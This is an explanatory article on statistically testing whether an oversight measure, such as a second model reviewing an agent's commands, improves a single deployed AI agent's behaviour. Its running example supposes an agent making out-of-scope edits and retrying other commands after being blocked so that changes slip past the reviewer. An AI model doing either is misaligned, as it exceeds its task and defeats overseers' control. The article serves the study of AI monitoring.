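# Testing whether an oversight measure works on a single deployed AI agent

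## What it means to test an oversight measure on one deployed agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using tools to read files, run commands or change records. Organizations usually put controls on the agents they deploy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), highlights access controls, which limit what an agent can see or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behavior before, during or after an action; and human approvals, which hold an action until a person has reviewed it. An oversight measure is any guardrail, monitor, approval step or review rule meant to improve an agent's behavior. The oversight regime is the set of all measures in force at a given time.

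Testing an oversight measure means finding out whether it causes better behavior. A company that runs a thousand separate copies of an agent could switch the measure on for a random half of them and compare the two groups. Many teams have only one deployment, meaning a single running agent system with its users, tools and stored state. If failures drop after they switch the measure on, they have no second system running without the measure over the same weeks to compare against.

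The running example is an invented coding agent that does 50 tasks a day, or 350 a week, for one software team. Over the long run, 8% of its tasks include an out-of-scope change, meaning an edit to a file or system that the task did not call for. For example, someone asks the agent to fix a date-parsing bug, and it also rewrites a deployment setting. On average, 4 tasks a day and 28 a week include such a change. The team grades every task from the record of changes and takes one reading a day, which is the share of that day's tasks with an out-of-scope change.

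The team now proposes having a second language model review any command that alters files or systems before the agent runs it. The second model reads the command alongside the task and either passes or blocks it. The existing tests, logs and code review stay as they are, so "off" means those safeguards alone and "on" means those safeguards plus the second-model review.

### The quantity to estimate

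Statisticians define a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would produce under different treatments. The example agent has two potential outcomes on day $t$: $Y_t(\text{on})$, the reading with the review running, and $Y_t(\text{off})$, the reading without it. The review's effect that day is the difference between them. Only one of the two can be observed, because each day happens once, under one setting. If the review runs on Tuesday and the reading is 6%, no log contains what the reading would have been without it.

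Yesterday's setting may also affect today's reading. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) defines causal effects for a single unit followed over time, drawing partly on data from a hedge fund that randomly allocated trading jobs to humans or algorithms. In the paper, the outcome at each step can depend on the whole path of treatments so far. With two possible settings a day, three days allow eight paths and 14 distinct potential outcomes across all the days, of which the team observes three. Over 28 days there are $2^{28}$ paths, about 268 million, and the team observes only one.

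Out of all the comparisons this allows, a team deciding whether to keep the review needs one in particular. The estimand, the exact quantity that a test sets out to estimate, is the average failure rate with the measure always on minus the average with it always off:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[Y_t(\text{on},\dots,\text{on}) - Y_t(\text{off},\dots,\text{off})\right]$$

If the example agent would average 8% out-of-scope tasks with the measure always off and 5% with it always on, $\tau$ is −3 percentage points, or ten to eleven fewer out-of-scope tasks a week. A team can't observe the agent under both conditions over the same period, so any estimate of $\tau$ relies on an assumption that lets the team use the readings it has in place of those it couldn't take. Designs for single deployments differ mainly in which assumption they need.

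The effect of the review on one task is a different quantity from $\tau$. The review can prevent an out-of-scope change, provoke one or make no difference, and on most tasks it will make no difference because the agent would have stayed in scope anyway. If the review ran on isolated tasks in an otherwise unreviewed system, averaging its effect over tasks doesn't give $\tau$ either, because weeks of continuous review may leave a cleaner codebase and different notes in the agent's memory, which change the tasks that follow. Bojinov and Shephard define a narrower effect of this kind, the difference that one more period of treatment makes given everything that has already happened. It is easier to estimate from one unit than $\tau$ is but, as they acknowledge, it depends on the path the experiment happened to take.

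A monitor's catch rate is even further from $\tau$, because it describes only the reviewer, and $\tau$ also depends on how the rest of the deployment responds. Suppose the second model flags 60% of out-of-scope changes in a set of labeled examples. At that rate, it would stop 2.4 of the 4 such changes a day and let 1.6 through, for a failure rate of 3.2% and an effect of −4.8 points. Now suppose the agent responds to a block by trying another command, and half of the blocked changes get in that way. Then 2.8 a day get through, the failure rate is 5.6%, and the effect is −2.4 points with the same catch rate. An agent that records each block in memory might instead attempt fewer such changes over time, and the effect would then be larger than the catch rate implies.

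The team can measure more than one outcome. A review that blocks legitimate commands may reduce both out-of-scope changes and completed tasks, so a sensible test includes a second estimand for tasks completed.

### Why there is no parallel control group

Reviewing a random 25 of the example agent's 50 daily tasks and comparing them with the other 25 can mislead, because the tasks share a codebase and a memory. The comparison would work well if the tasks didn't affect each other. But an out-of-scope change made during an unreviewed task alters files that a reviewed task reads an hour later, and a note the agent writes after being blocked ("do not edit the deployment settings") also guides its unreviewed tasks. Each group therefore receives part of the other's treatment, and the difference between them might be near zero even if reviewing every task would help a great deal.

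Randomizing by user has the same problem with shared code, and there are usually few users. With eight engineers, four would work under each condition, and one heavy user could decide the result. A second full deployment would need its own users sending it real work, so most teams would have to split the traffic they are trying to study.

That leaves comparing the agent with itself at different times. Medicine has long faced the same problem, because doctors routinely try a patient on one therapy and then another. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that these informal before-and-after comparisons can make a therapy look either more or less effective than it is, because of placebo effects, patients' desire to please and the natural course of disease. The more rigorous version is the n-of-1 trial, a randomized crossover trial in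 which one subject receives each condition several times. Online experimenters use the same kind of design, which they call a "switchback". *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) describes one case in which a client is assigned to different versions of an app for 30 minutes at a time.

### What can pass for an effect

A simple model makes it easier to see where such comparisons go wrong. In the basic case that Piccininni and colleagues set out, the reading on day $k$ depends on three things:

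$$Y_k = f(A_k, U, \varepsilon_k)$$

Here $A_k$ is that day's setting, $U$ is everything about the subject that stays fixed during the trial, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise unrelated to the noise on any other day. For the example agent, $U$ would cover the underlying model, its instructions, its tools and the kind of work its users send. If this statistical model holds and the team fixes the schedule of on and off days beforehand, the difference between the average outcome on on-days and the average outcome on off-days is an unbiased estimate of the effect for that subject. Earlier days' settings don't affect the current day's outcome under this model, so the effect of turning the measure on for one day is the same as the effect of keeping it on always.

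Real deployments depart from this model in several ways. Teams rarely fix the schedule beforehand. Instead, they add a measure after an unusually bad week, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without the measure (regression to the mean). The failure rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the review (nonstationarity, or drift), such as when the vendor updates the AI model, new engineers arrive, or the project moves from new features to maintenance. The effects of one condition can also persist into the next (carryover). For example, damage from an unreviewed week may still be in the codebase once the review is on.

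Other changes that coincide with the oversight measure are probably very common. For example, the release that switches on the review might also rewrite the agent's instructions. Finally, the measurement may change. If the second model logs every suspicious command and graders start reading that log, they may find out-of-scope changes that they used to miss. The recorded failure rate could then rise while the true rate falls.

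The noise causes trouble even without any of these, because bad days tend to come together. A messy refactoring keeps the agent in unfamiliar code from Monday to Thursday, and all four readings run high. Autocorrelation is this resemblance between readings taken close together in time, and its simplest measure, $r$, is the correlation between one day's reading and the next. When the correlation fades geometrically ($r$ at one day apart, $r^2$ at two), $n$ readings carry about as much information about the average as

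$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. Four weeks of daily readings with $r = 0.4$ are worth $28 \times 0.6/1.4 = 12$.

The factor comes from the variance of an average. With independent readings that variance is $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single reading. Correlated readings add a covariance term for every pair of days, and the derivation in *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) sums those terms to

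$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left[\frac{1+r}{1-r} - \frac{2r(1-r^n)}{n(1-r)^2}\right]$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks as $n$ grows, and dropping it gives the approximation. Keeping it would give 12.4 instead of 12 here, so the approximation changes the result only slightly. *Methods for Estimating Wet Bulb Globe Temperature From Remote and Low‐Cost Data* uses the same approximation on hourly and daily readings.

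For the example agent, the drop from 28 effective readings to 12 is large enough to change a decision. It widens the error on the average by a factor of about 1.5, so an interval that looks like plus or minus 2 points is really plus or minus 3, as large as the whole drop from 8% to 5%. Treating the 1,400 tasks in the four weeks as independent trials would understate the error even more, because tasks on the same day share the same code and much the same users. If the correlation fades more slowly than geometrically, as it would under gradual drift, the effective number of readings is below 12.

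Adjusting for correlation between observations makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't recover the missing information. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* simulated single series with one change at a known date. The chance of detecting a real effect fell as autocorrelation rose, even though the analysis used standard errors designed for correlated data.

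### The state of practice

Official documents on AI agents recommend oversight measures much more often than they explain how to test one in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that governance mechanisms for agents are only starting to emerge, and that the evidence behind current risk-management practices varies considerably in maturity. IMDA advises organizations to audit human oversight regularly to check that it stays effective, and suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Those figures can expose a reviewer who approves everything. But like a catch rate, neither figure compares the failure rate with the reviewer to the rate without one.

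*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest official survey of monitoring after deployment. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent". Several of the gaps it records directly affect testing a measure. Practitioners lack agreed ways to set performance baselines, find drift hard to detect, and often have no reliable ground truth. For the example agent, somebody still has to decide whether each change was in scope. One workshop participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects the monitoring of drift. This matters for testing because a team that responds to every bad reading with a new measure soon has no period on record in which the failure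 rate changed without a new intervention, and so has no baseline for judging the next measure.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, ranging from functionality to large-scale impacts. All six concern the state of a system, and none covers whether a particular safeguard caused a change in that state. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may already exist under other names in research outside AI, which seems right for this problem.

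The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in December 2024, is about measuring the causal effects of AI tools in public services. It notes that few impact evaluations of these tools had been done by then, and it gives no special attention to guardrails. It advises evaluators to look for a feasible experiment first, since digital delivery gives them unusual control over who gets a tool and when. However, most of the designs it covers are meant for many people or sites. Matching, regression discontinuity (comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off) and difference-in-differences (comparing changes over time between two groups) all require data on people the intervention did not reach.

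Two hypothetical cases in the UK government's guidance come closer to a single deployment. In one, 12 grant officers assess applications over 20 working days, and each day the evaluators choose at random which officers may use an AI fraud checker. The government warns that switching between working with and without the checker could confuse the officers and produce different results from steady use. An experiment that switches a measure on and off may therefore not measure the effect of leaving it on all the time.

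The other case is a single chatbot on a single website, introduced two months after the site was overhauled. User satisfaction improves a little after the overhaul and more sharply after the chatbot is introduced. The evaluators conclude, with support from surveys and interviews, that the chatbot contributed more. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the guidance itself, improvements can take a while to appear. If the overhaul's benefits had arrived two months late, satisfaction would have followed the same curve.

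## How a deployed agent's measured behavior moves without any new measure

The example agent's failure rate would change from week to week even if the team never switched on the second-model review. A test has to separate these changes from the review's effect, so the team needs to know roughly how large they get and what causes them. Two studies from 2026 are especially useful for this, one of a fixed model queried for three months and one of a working agent graded for five months.

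### Daily and weekly rhythms

The simplest case is a model that nobody is supposed to be changing. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports a test that sent the same physics question to one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question listed four statements about batteries and bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1. A straight line fitted to the scores over the three months had no significant slope (p = 0.303), so there was no sign of long-run drift.

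They then looked for rhythms with Fourier analysis, which treats a series of readings as a sum of waves:

$$Y_t = \bar Y + \sum_j A_j \cos(2\pi f_j t + \phi_j)$$

Each wave has a frequency $f_j$ in cycles per day, a height $A_j$ and a starting point $\phi_j$. Multiplying each reading by the height of a seven-day wave at that moment and adding up the products shows how much of that wave the series contains. The products accumulate if the readings tend to rise and fall with the wave, and mostly cancel otherwise. Doing this for many frequencies gives a power spectrum, which divides the variance of the series among them. Tschisgale and Wulff also shuffled the readings 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and counted a frequency as significant if its power exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled versions.

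Six peaks passed, at periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. There was no peak at 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff explain by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves at $1 + 1/7$ and $1 - 1/7$ cycles per day, which have periods of 21 and 28 hours. Together the six waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.139 from lowest to highest. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load, since a provider might run a model more cheaply at busy hours, but they did not test this.

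The evidence for a rhythm is weaker than those figures suggest. The threshold passes 5% of frequencies by chance, so about four of the spectrum's roughly 87 would pass without any rhythm. Sampling noise alone could also explain nearly all the variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would have a variance of $0.260^2/10 \approx 0.0068$ even if the model never changed. The power reported for the six peaks implies a total variance of about 0.0069. If a fifth of the variance were really periodic, the total should have been above 0.008.

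No study of newer models has settled the matter. The closest is *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), which ran about a hundred short tests on 16 models between 17 and 31 August 2026, most of them daily. Scores fluctuated enough to change the models' ranking from one day to the next, and no model showed a consistent trend. But every run started at 2 a.m., so the study could not detect a daily rhythm, and it covered only two weekly cycles. Some of the ranking changes were probably chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, and a score based on a hundred pass-or-fail tests can easily be off by a few points.

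People use the agent on a weekly schedule, whether or not the model itself changes over the week. Suppose the example agent's failure rate is 9% on weekdays, when engineers send it large jobs, and 5.5% at weekends, which averages to 8% over the week. A team that compares Tuesday to Thursday without the review against Friday to Sunday with it will see a drop from 9% to 6.7%, even if the review has no effect. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over whole weeks, and that advice holds even if the rhythm they reported turns out to be noise.

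### Changes behind a fixed model name

A model can also change in steps. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses programs call to reach a model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps.

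They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They detected no change between June and December 2025 in the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff used. That is consistent with the flat trend line, but it is little evidence for or against rhythms, because a 24-hour window averages out anything that repeats daily.

Over a longer period, even a dated version's behavior may change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide how much to invest in fictional startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A dated version of GPT-4.1 received the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. Tested together, the nine effects of founder characteristics had changed (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after a strict correction for testing nine at once. Over five weeks in autumn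 2026, Facchini found no detectable change in three models, including the same version of GPT-4.1, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell by half, but it had changed nearly as much between the two halves of a single run, so Facchini interprets the drop as instability.

A few weeks without movement are therefore quite plausible for the example agent's underlying model, but the team can't take them for granted.

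### Scores that depend on the reviewer

Someone also has to grade a deployed agent's work, and the grading can change more than the agent does. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruiting firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches, and scored each against a checklist of nine areas such as latency, interruptions and conversation structure. The reliability index is the average across the nine areas, in standard deviations.

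Their model of a score has three parts:

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

Here $y_{irt}$ is the score that reviewer $r$ gives interview $i$ in batch $t$. The agent's state in that batch is $\theta_t$, the reviewer's severity is $\gamma_r$ (negative for a strict reviewer), and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ covers everything particular to the interview. Now let $s_r$ be the share of a batch that reviewer $r$ scores, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change from one batch to a later one. The raw average then changes by

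$$\Delta\theta + \sum_r \gamma_r\,\Delta s_r + \text{noise}$$

The middle term has nothing to do with the agent, yet at micro1 it offset most of the improvement. Reviewer A scored alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch. B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on the same batches. By 10 August B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which pulled the raw average down by $0.43 \times 0.79 = 0.34$. The adjusted index had risen 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average only 0.13. Over the whole period the adjusted index rose 0.53, while the raw trend was flat.

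Zhang and Esposito could recover the improvement because the reviewers overlapped. When A and B score the same batch, they are scoring the same agent, so subtracting one average from the other cancels $\theta_t$ and leaves the difference in severity. When A scores two batches, subtracting A's averages cancels A's severity and leaves the change in the agent. If A had left on the day B arrived, Zhang and Esposito could not have distinguished a stricter reviewer from a worse agent.

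The adjusted index assumes that neither reviewer systematically gets the harder interviews within a batch and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. Severity stayed only roughly constant, since the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, more variation than chance would explain (p = 0.01). Reassuringly, A's scores alone show a slightly steeper improvement than the adjusted index. But if both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, the result would look the same as an improvement in the agent.

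A single correction for strictness wouldn't have worked either. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure, and it flagged critical failures less often. The widest gaps were in areas that call for a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Deciding whether a code change is out of scope also calls for a judgment of degree.

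Suppose grader A finds out-of-scope changes in 8% of the example agent's tasks before the review and 5% after it. Grader B, who reads "scope" more narrowly, would report 11% and 8%. If A grades the weeks before the review and B grades the weeks after, the recorded rate is 8% in both periods, and the team concludes that the review had no effect. If both graded the same few hundred tasks, the team could measure the three-point gap between them and subtract it.

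### Movement between logged changes

A change log is a dated record of everything that could alter the agent's behavior or its measurement. Zhang and Esposito reconstructed one from micro1's code repository and found three updates to the live agent, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. For each update, they compared the two batches before it with the two after. The April update replaced the voice model and rewrote much of the prompt. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations around that update, and critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The index didn't move around the 16 July update and rose by 0.12 standard deviations around the 29 July update.

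As a check, they looked at dates when the vendor launched new models that micro1 had not adopted. Nothing in the live agent should have changed on these placebo dates, which can also be used to test a time-series model. Only the 23 April launch was usable, because the July launches fell too close to the 16 July update. The index moved by 0.02 around that launch, compared with 0.20 around the April update. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each comparison rests on four batches and the two April comparisons share some of them. This is also very likely why critical failures rose by 4.0 points around the placebo date.

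The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent update. The log contains no entry that explains it. Someone may have changed a setting stored outside the repository, the vendor may have changed the model without changing its name, or different candidates may have been applying. If micro1 had switched on a new guardrail in the last week of May, anyone comparing the index before and after would have credited the guardrail with a larger improvement than any that accompanied a logged update.

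Zhang and Esposito used this unexplained movement to estimate how long a reading stays useful. They treat the agent's state as a random walk, in which each week adds an independent step with variance $q$. If the uncertainty just after the last batch has variance $P$, then after $h$ weeks it has grown to

$$P + qh$$

They estimated the standard deviation of one week's unexplained movement at 0.086, so $q \approx 0.0074$. Their forecasts imply a $P$ of about 0.003. They then calculated when the uncertainty would reach 0.20, the size of the largest change around an update. Solving $0.003 + 0.0074h = 0.20^2$ gives $h \approx 5$. After five weeks without new grading, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

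The 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so the five-week estimate is a rough guide at best. The random walk also fits poorly. When Zhang and Esposito let the index jump freely in late May as well as at the three updates, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. The index seems to have stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. If so, a reading remains valid until the next jump, and the firm can't know when that will be.

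The only outside check on the reviewers was micro1's count of support tickets by category, which began in May. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This comparison removes anything that affects all tickets alike, such as traffic or a change in the ticket form. The relative decline agrees with the adjusted index and not with the flat raw average. However, interview tickets did not fall in absolute terms; they did not keep pace with technical tickets or with the number of interviews. Applicants may also have become more or less willing to complain, because referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April and only 44% in August.

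Although the improvement and the tickets agree, Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluation program made Zara better. The program covered the whole deployment and its intensity was never deliberately varied, so they had nothing to compare with. The timing of repairs didn't link them to the program either. If the reviewers' findings had prompted the engineers' work, code changes might have clustered in the week after findings arrived, but 63% fell in that window, against 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence either way, because their simulations show that the test would often miss a real link.

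They do say it would have worked to record, at the time, which finding led to which repair, and to vary the amount of evaluation over time according to a plan. Introducing evaluation to one group of candidates before another would fail, because a repair to a shared agent reaches everyone at once. The example team faces the same problem if it reviews only half its tasks.

### Logging what moves and holding it fixed

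**The vendor's model.** Four of the six companies whose documentation Facchini examined offer general model names that they redirect to newer versions over time. A dated name is safer, but OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure can alter the same model's output a few times a year, and Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in its changelog but did not indicate in the model's responses. The example team should therefore use dated names, store the requested and returned model names with every call, and check the vendor's changelog on a schedule. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes holding back a model update until it passes a set of tests. This is sensible for updates that a team can refuse, but it doesn't help with silent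 ones.

For those, the team can rerun a fixed set of stored tasks every week. *RADE* (2026) suggests tracking the share of such tasks whose outcome differs between versions. That share needs a baseline, because an agent's behavior varies by chance. If every stored task has an 8% risk of an out-of-scope change, outcomes will differ between two runs of an unchanged agent on $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92$, or about 15%, of tasks. The team can estimate the baseline by running the set twice on the same day. The one-letter probe that Chauvin and colleagues used is far more sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. However, it works only where the vendor returns probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change matters for the agent's work.

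**The team's own changes.** The log should record when each change began to affect live tasks, which may be days after an engineer wrote the code. It should include changes to settings kept outside the repository, edits to the agent's instructions, new tools and permissions, and any clearing of the agent's memory. During a test, the team should postpone whatever changes it can. An urgent fix can't wait, but the team can allow for it in the analysis if it is logged.

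**The mix of tasks.** Interviews for software jobs rose from 17% of Zara's total in March to 27% in May, around the time critical failures were rising. Suppose the example agent makes out-of-scope changes in 5% of bug fixes and 14% of refactoring jobs, and a third of its tasks are refactoring. Its overall rate is 8%. If refactoring falls to a sixth of the work, the rate drops to 6.5% even though the agent handles both kinds of task as before. The remedy is to label each task when it arrives, calculate a failure rate for each type, and average those rates using the same weights in every period. The labels should be based on the request, not the agent's actions, because the review may change those actions.

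An agent's measured behavior can change because its users change their requests. Engineers may learn what goes wrong and start writing "change only the parser", which lowers the failure rate. Users can also lose interest in testing the agent, as customers did in Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run shop. If the team stores each request with a pseudonymous user label, it can check whether the same people's requests have changed over time. But it shouldn't automatically adjust for these changes. If engineers write narrower requests *because* the review keeps blocking the agent, that is part of the effect of leaving the review on.

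**Graders and model judges.** Teams that can't pay people to grade 350 tasks a week often use another language model as the judge. Zhang and Esposito advise treating each version of a judge as a new reviewer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models on the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each.

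If a new version of the judge is uniformly more lenient, the team only needs to correct for the shift. If it ranks items in a different order, the team has to rescore the old items with it, because no correction to the old scores can recover the new order. If it scores nearly everything alike, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of items are enough to tell which of these problems a new version has.

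If the example team keeps the full record of every task, it can have one version of the judge grade the entire test at the end, with the tasks in random order and no indication of whether the review was on. If people do the grading, the team can mix some old tasks into each week's batch, which would reveal the kind of gradual change in standards that Zhang and Esposito couldn't rule out. The judge should also be a different model from the one that reviews the agent's commands, because otherwise a single vendor update could change both the review and the grading used to test it.

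A team that needs scores as it goes can check whether the judge has changed by using the method in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). The current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items. Neither the agent nor its users can affect those items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. Li detected an unannounced switch of judge in all 60 trial runs, using a test designed for continuous checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated as each new score arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

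Fixed items can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with human graders when it gets new kinds of cases. If the example agent's work shifts from Python to database migrations, the judge may still score the old Python items perfectly while misjudging the migrations, so people also need to grade a small random sample of each week's new tasks.

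## Before-and-after comparisons and regression to the mean

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average failure rate before a measure from the average after it. The result equals the measure's effect only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Logging changes and keeping the grading consistent remove some other reasons the rate might differ. But a team also chooses when to switch the measure on, often just after something has gone wrong.

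### What to expect after a bad week

Suppose the example agent makes out-of-scope changes in 49 of its 350 tasks one week, a rate of 14%, and the team switches on the second-model review the following Monday. Write $Y_t$ for the reading in week $t$ and $m$ for the long-run mean. If the readings vary around a stable mean with a stable spread, the best straight-line prediction of next week's reading from this week's is

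$$E[Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t = y] = m + r(y - m), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_t, Y_{t+1})}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_t)}$$

The slope that minimizes the squared prediction error is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Both weeks have the same variance, so the slope equals $r$, the correlation between one week's reading and the next. The formula gives the exact expectation when the readings follow a bell curve and an approximation otherwise. Since $r$ is below 1, we expect a lower reading the week after an unusually high one.

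To find $r$, split each reading into the agent's true rate that week and the sampling error from observing only 350 tasks. Suppose the true weekly rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next. The sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/350}$, or 1.45 points, and is unrelated from week to week. It adds to the variance of the readings but not to their covariance, so

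$$r = \frac{0.5 \times 2^2}{2^2 + 1.45^2} = \frac{2}{6.1} \approx 0.33$$

The expected reading for the next week is $8 + 0.33 \times 6$, or about 10%. Even if the team does nothing, it should expect a four-point improvement, or 14 fewer out-of-scope tasks. That is more than the three-point improvement from a review that cut the long-run rate from 8% to 5%.

About two of the six points by which the bad week exceeded the mean were probably sampling luck. The other four arose because the agent had a harder week, but half of that excess fades by the following week. If it keeps halving each week, the next four weeks average 8.9%, and a team that compares them with the bad week will wrongly credit the review with a five-point drop.

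*Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error increases. If the team graded only 50 tasks a week, the sampling error would be 3.8 points and $r$ would be 0.11. After a 14% week, the predicted rate would then be 8.6%.

A 14% week should be rare, about one in 130 on these assumptions, and most teams would react to something milder. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives the average drop after any reading above a cutoff $k$:

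$$C\sigma(1-r), \qquad C = \frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{k-m}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the readings, $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $1-\Phi(z)$ is the area under that curve to the right of $z$. The example agent's readings have $\sigma = 2.47$ points. If the team acts whenever a week's reading exceeds 10%, which happens in about one week in five, then $z = 0.81$ and $C = 1.37$. The weeks that trigger action average 11.4%, and the weeks after them average 9.1%, so a measure that has no effect will appear to lower the reading by 2.3 points on average.

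These drops can be much larger in real data. Linden describes chronically ill members of a health plan over two years when the plan ran no program for them. The costliest fifth of patients averaged between \$20,000 and \$27,000 in the first year, depending on the disease, and between \$7,000 and \$10,000 in the second. The formula can also underestimate regression to the mean when readings are lopsided. In one untreated group, the people with the worst health scores improved by 8.3 points, while the formula predicted 3.4. An agent's failure rate is probably lopsided too, since it can't go below zero but can be very high in an occasional week.

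### Connecticut's speeding crackdown

The classic case is Connecticut's crackdown on speeding in 1955. Traffic accidents killed 324 people in the state that year, the highest toll of the decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for 30 days on a first offense and for longer on repeat offenses. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, a drop of 12.3%, and Ribicoff declared the program worthwhile.

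Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, put those two numbers into a series running from 1951 to 1959. The 1956 drop was barely the largest in the series, and less than half the size of the previous year's rise. They argued that the record toll of 1955 had plausibly caused the crackdown, in which case one would expect a lower figure in 1956 whatever Ribicoff did. If deaths were independent events with a constant risk, chance alone would also typically make yearly counts around 300 differ by about 25.

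Four neighboring states provided a rough comparison. Deaths per head fell in all of them in 1956, and they fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, which weakens the case for the crackdown. But Connecticut's rate kept falling through 1959 while Rhode Island's rose, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined grew every year. Regression to the mean, which explains one ordinary year after an extreme one, doesn't readily explain a gap that widens for three more years. The most favorable statistical test gave a one-tailed p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown may have worked but the evidence was not decisive.

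Data from the later years and the neighboring states showed that the original comparison was weak, but also made the case for the crackdown stronger than that comparison had. A team with one agent has no comparison group like the neighboring states, but it can usually get data from more weeks.

### A four-day baseline

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reports a before-and-after comparison for a safeguard called Governor. Governor runs on DunCrew, an agent that does programming, web research and document work from a user's computer. Software labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. If the sequence triggers a rule, such as one against twelve exploratory steps in a row, Governor adds a warning to the text the model reads before its next step, though the model can ignore it.

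Deng switched Governor on on 31 March 2026. In the four days before, the agent succeeded in 89 of 101 tasks (88.1%). In the next four it succeeded in 232 of 246 (94.3%). To test the difference of 6.2 points, pool the 26 failures in 347 tasks into one failure rate, $\hat p = 0.075$. If Governor made no difference, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\tfrac{1}{101}+\tfrac{1}{246}\right)} = 0.031$$

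The difference is 1.99 standard errors (p = 0.047). With Yates's correction, a conservative adjustment for small counts, p is 0.08. Governor applies this correction when it tests whether to adjust its rules, and the main result would fail that test.

Both p-values assume independent tasks. If autocorrelation halved the effective sample, the uncorrected p-value would rise to 0.16.

A bigger problem is that the baseline ran from Friday to Monday and the follow-up from Tuesday to Friday, so any weekly cycle in the work would affect the comparison. The workload did change, from about 25 tasks a day to 62. The average task shortened from 22.2 steps to 14.0, and average use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) fell by 44%. Deng credits both reductions to Governor, but simpler requests would have the same effect. The step counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's average of 8.7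 steps across all 347 tasks, since 22.2 and 14.0 imply an overall average of about 16.

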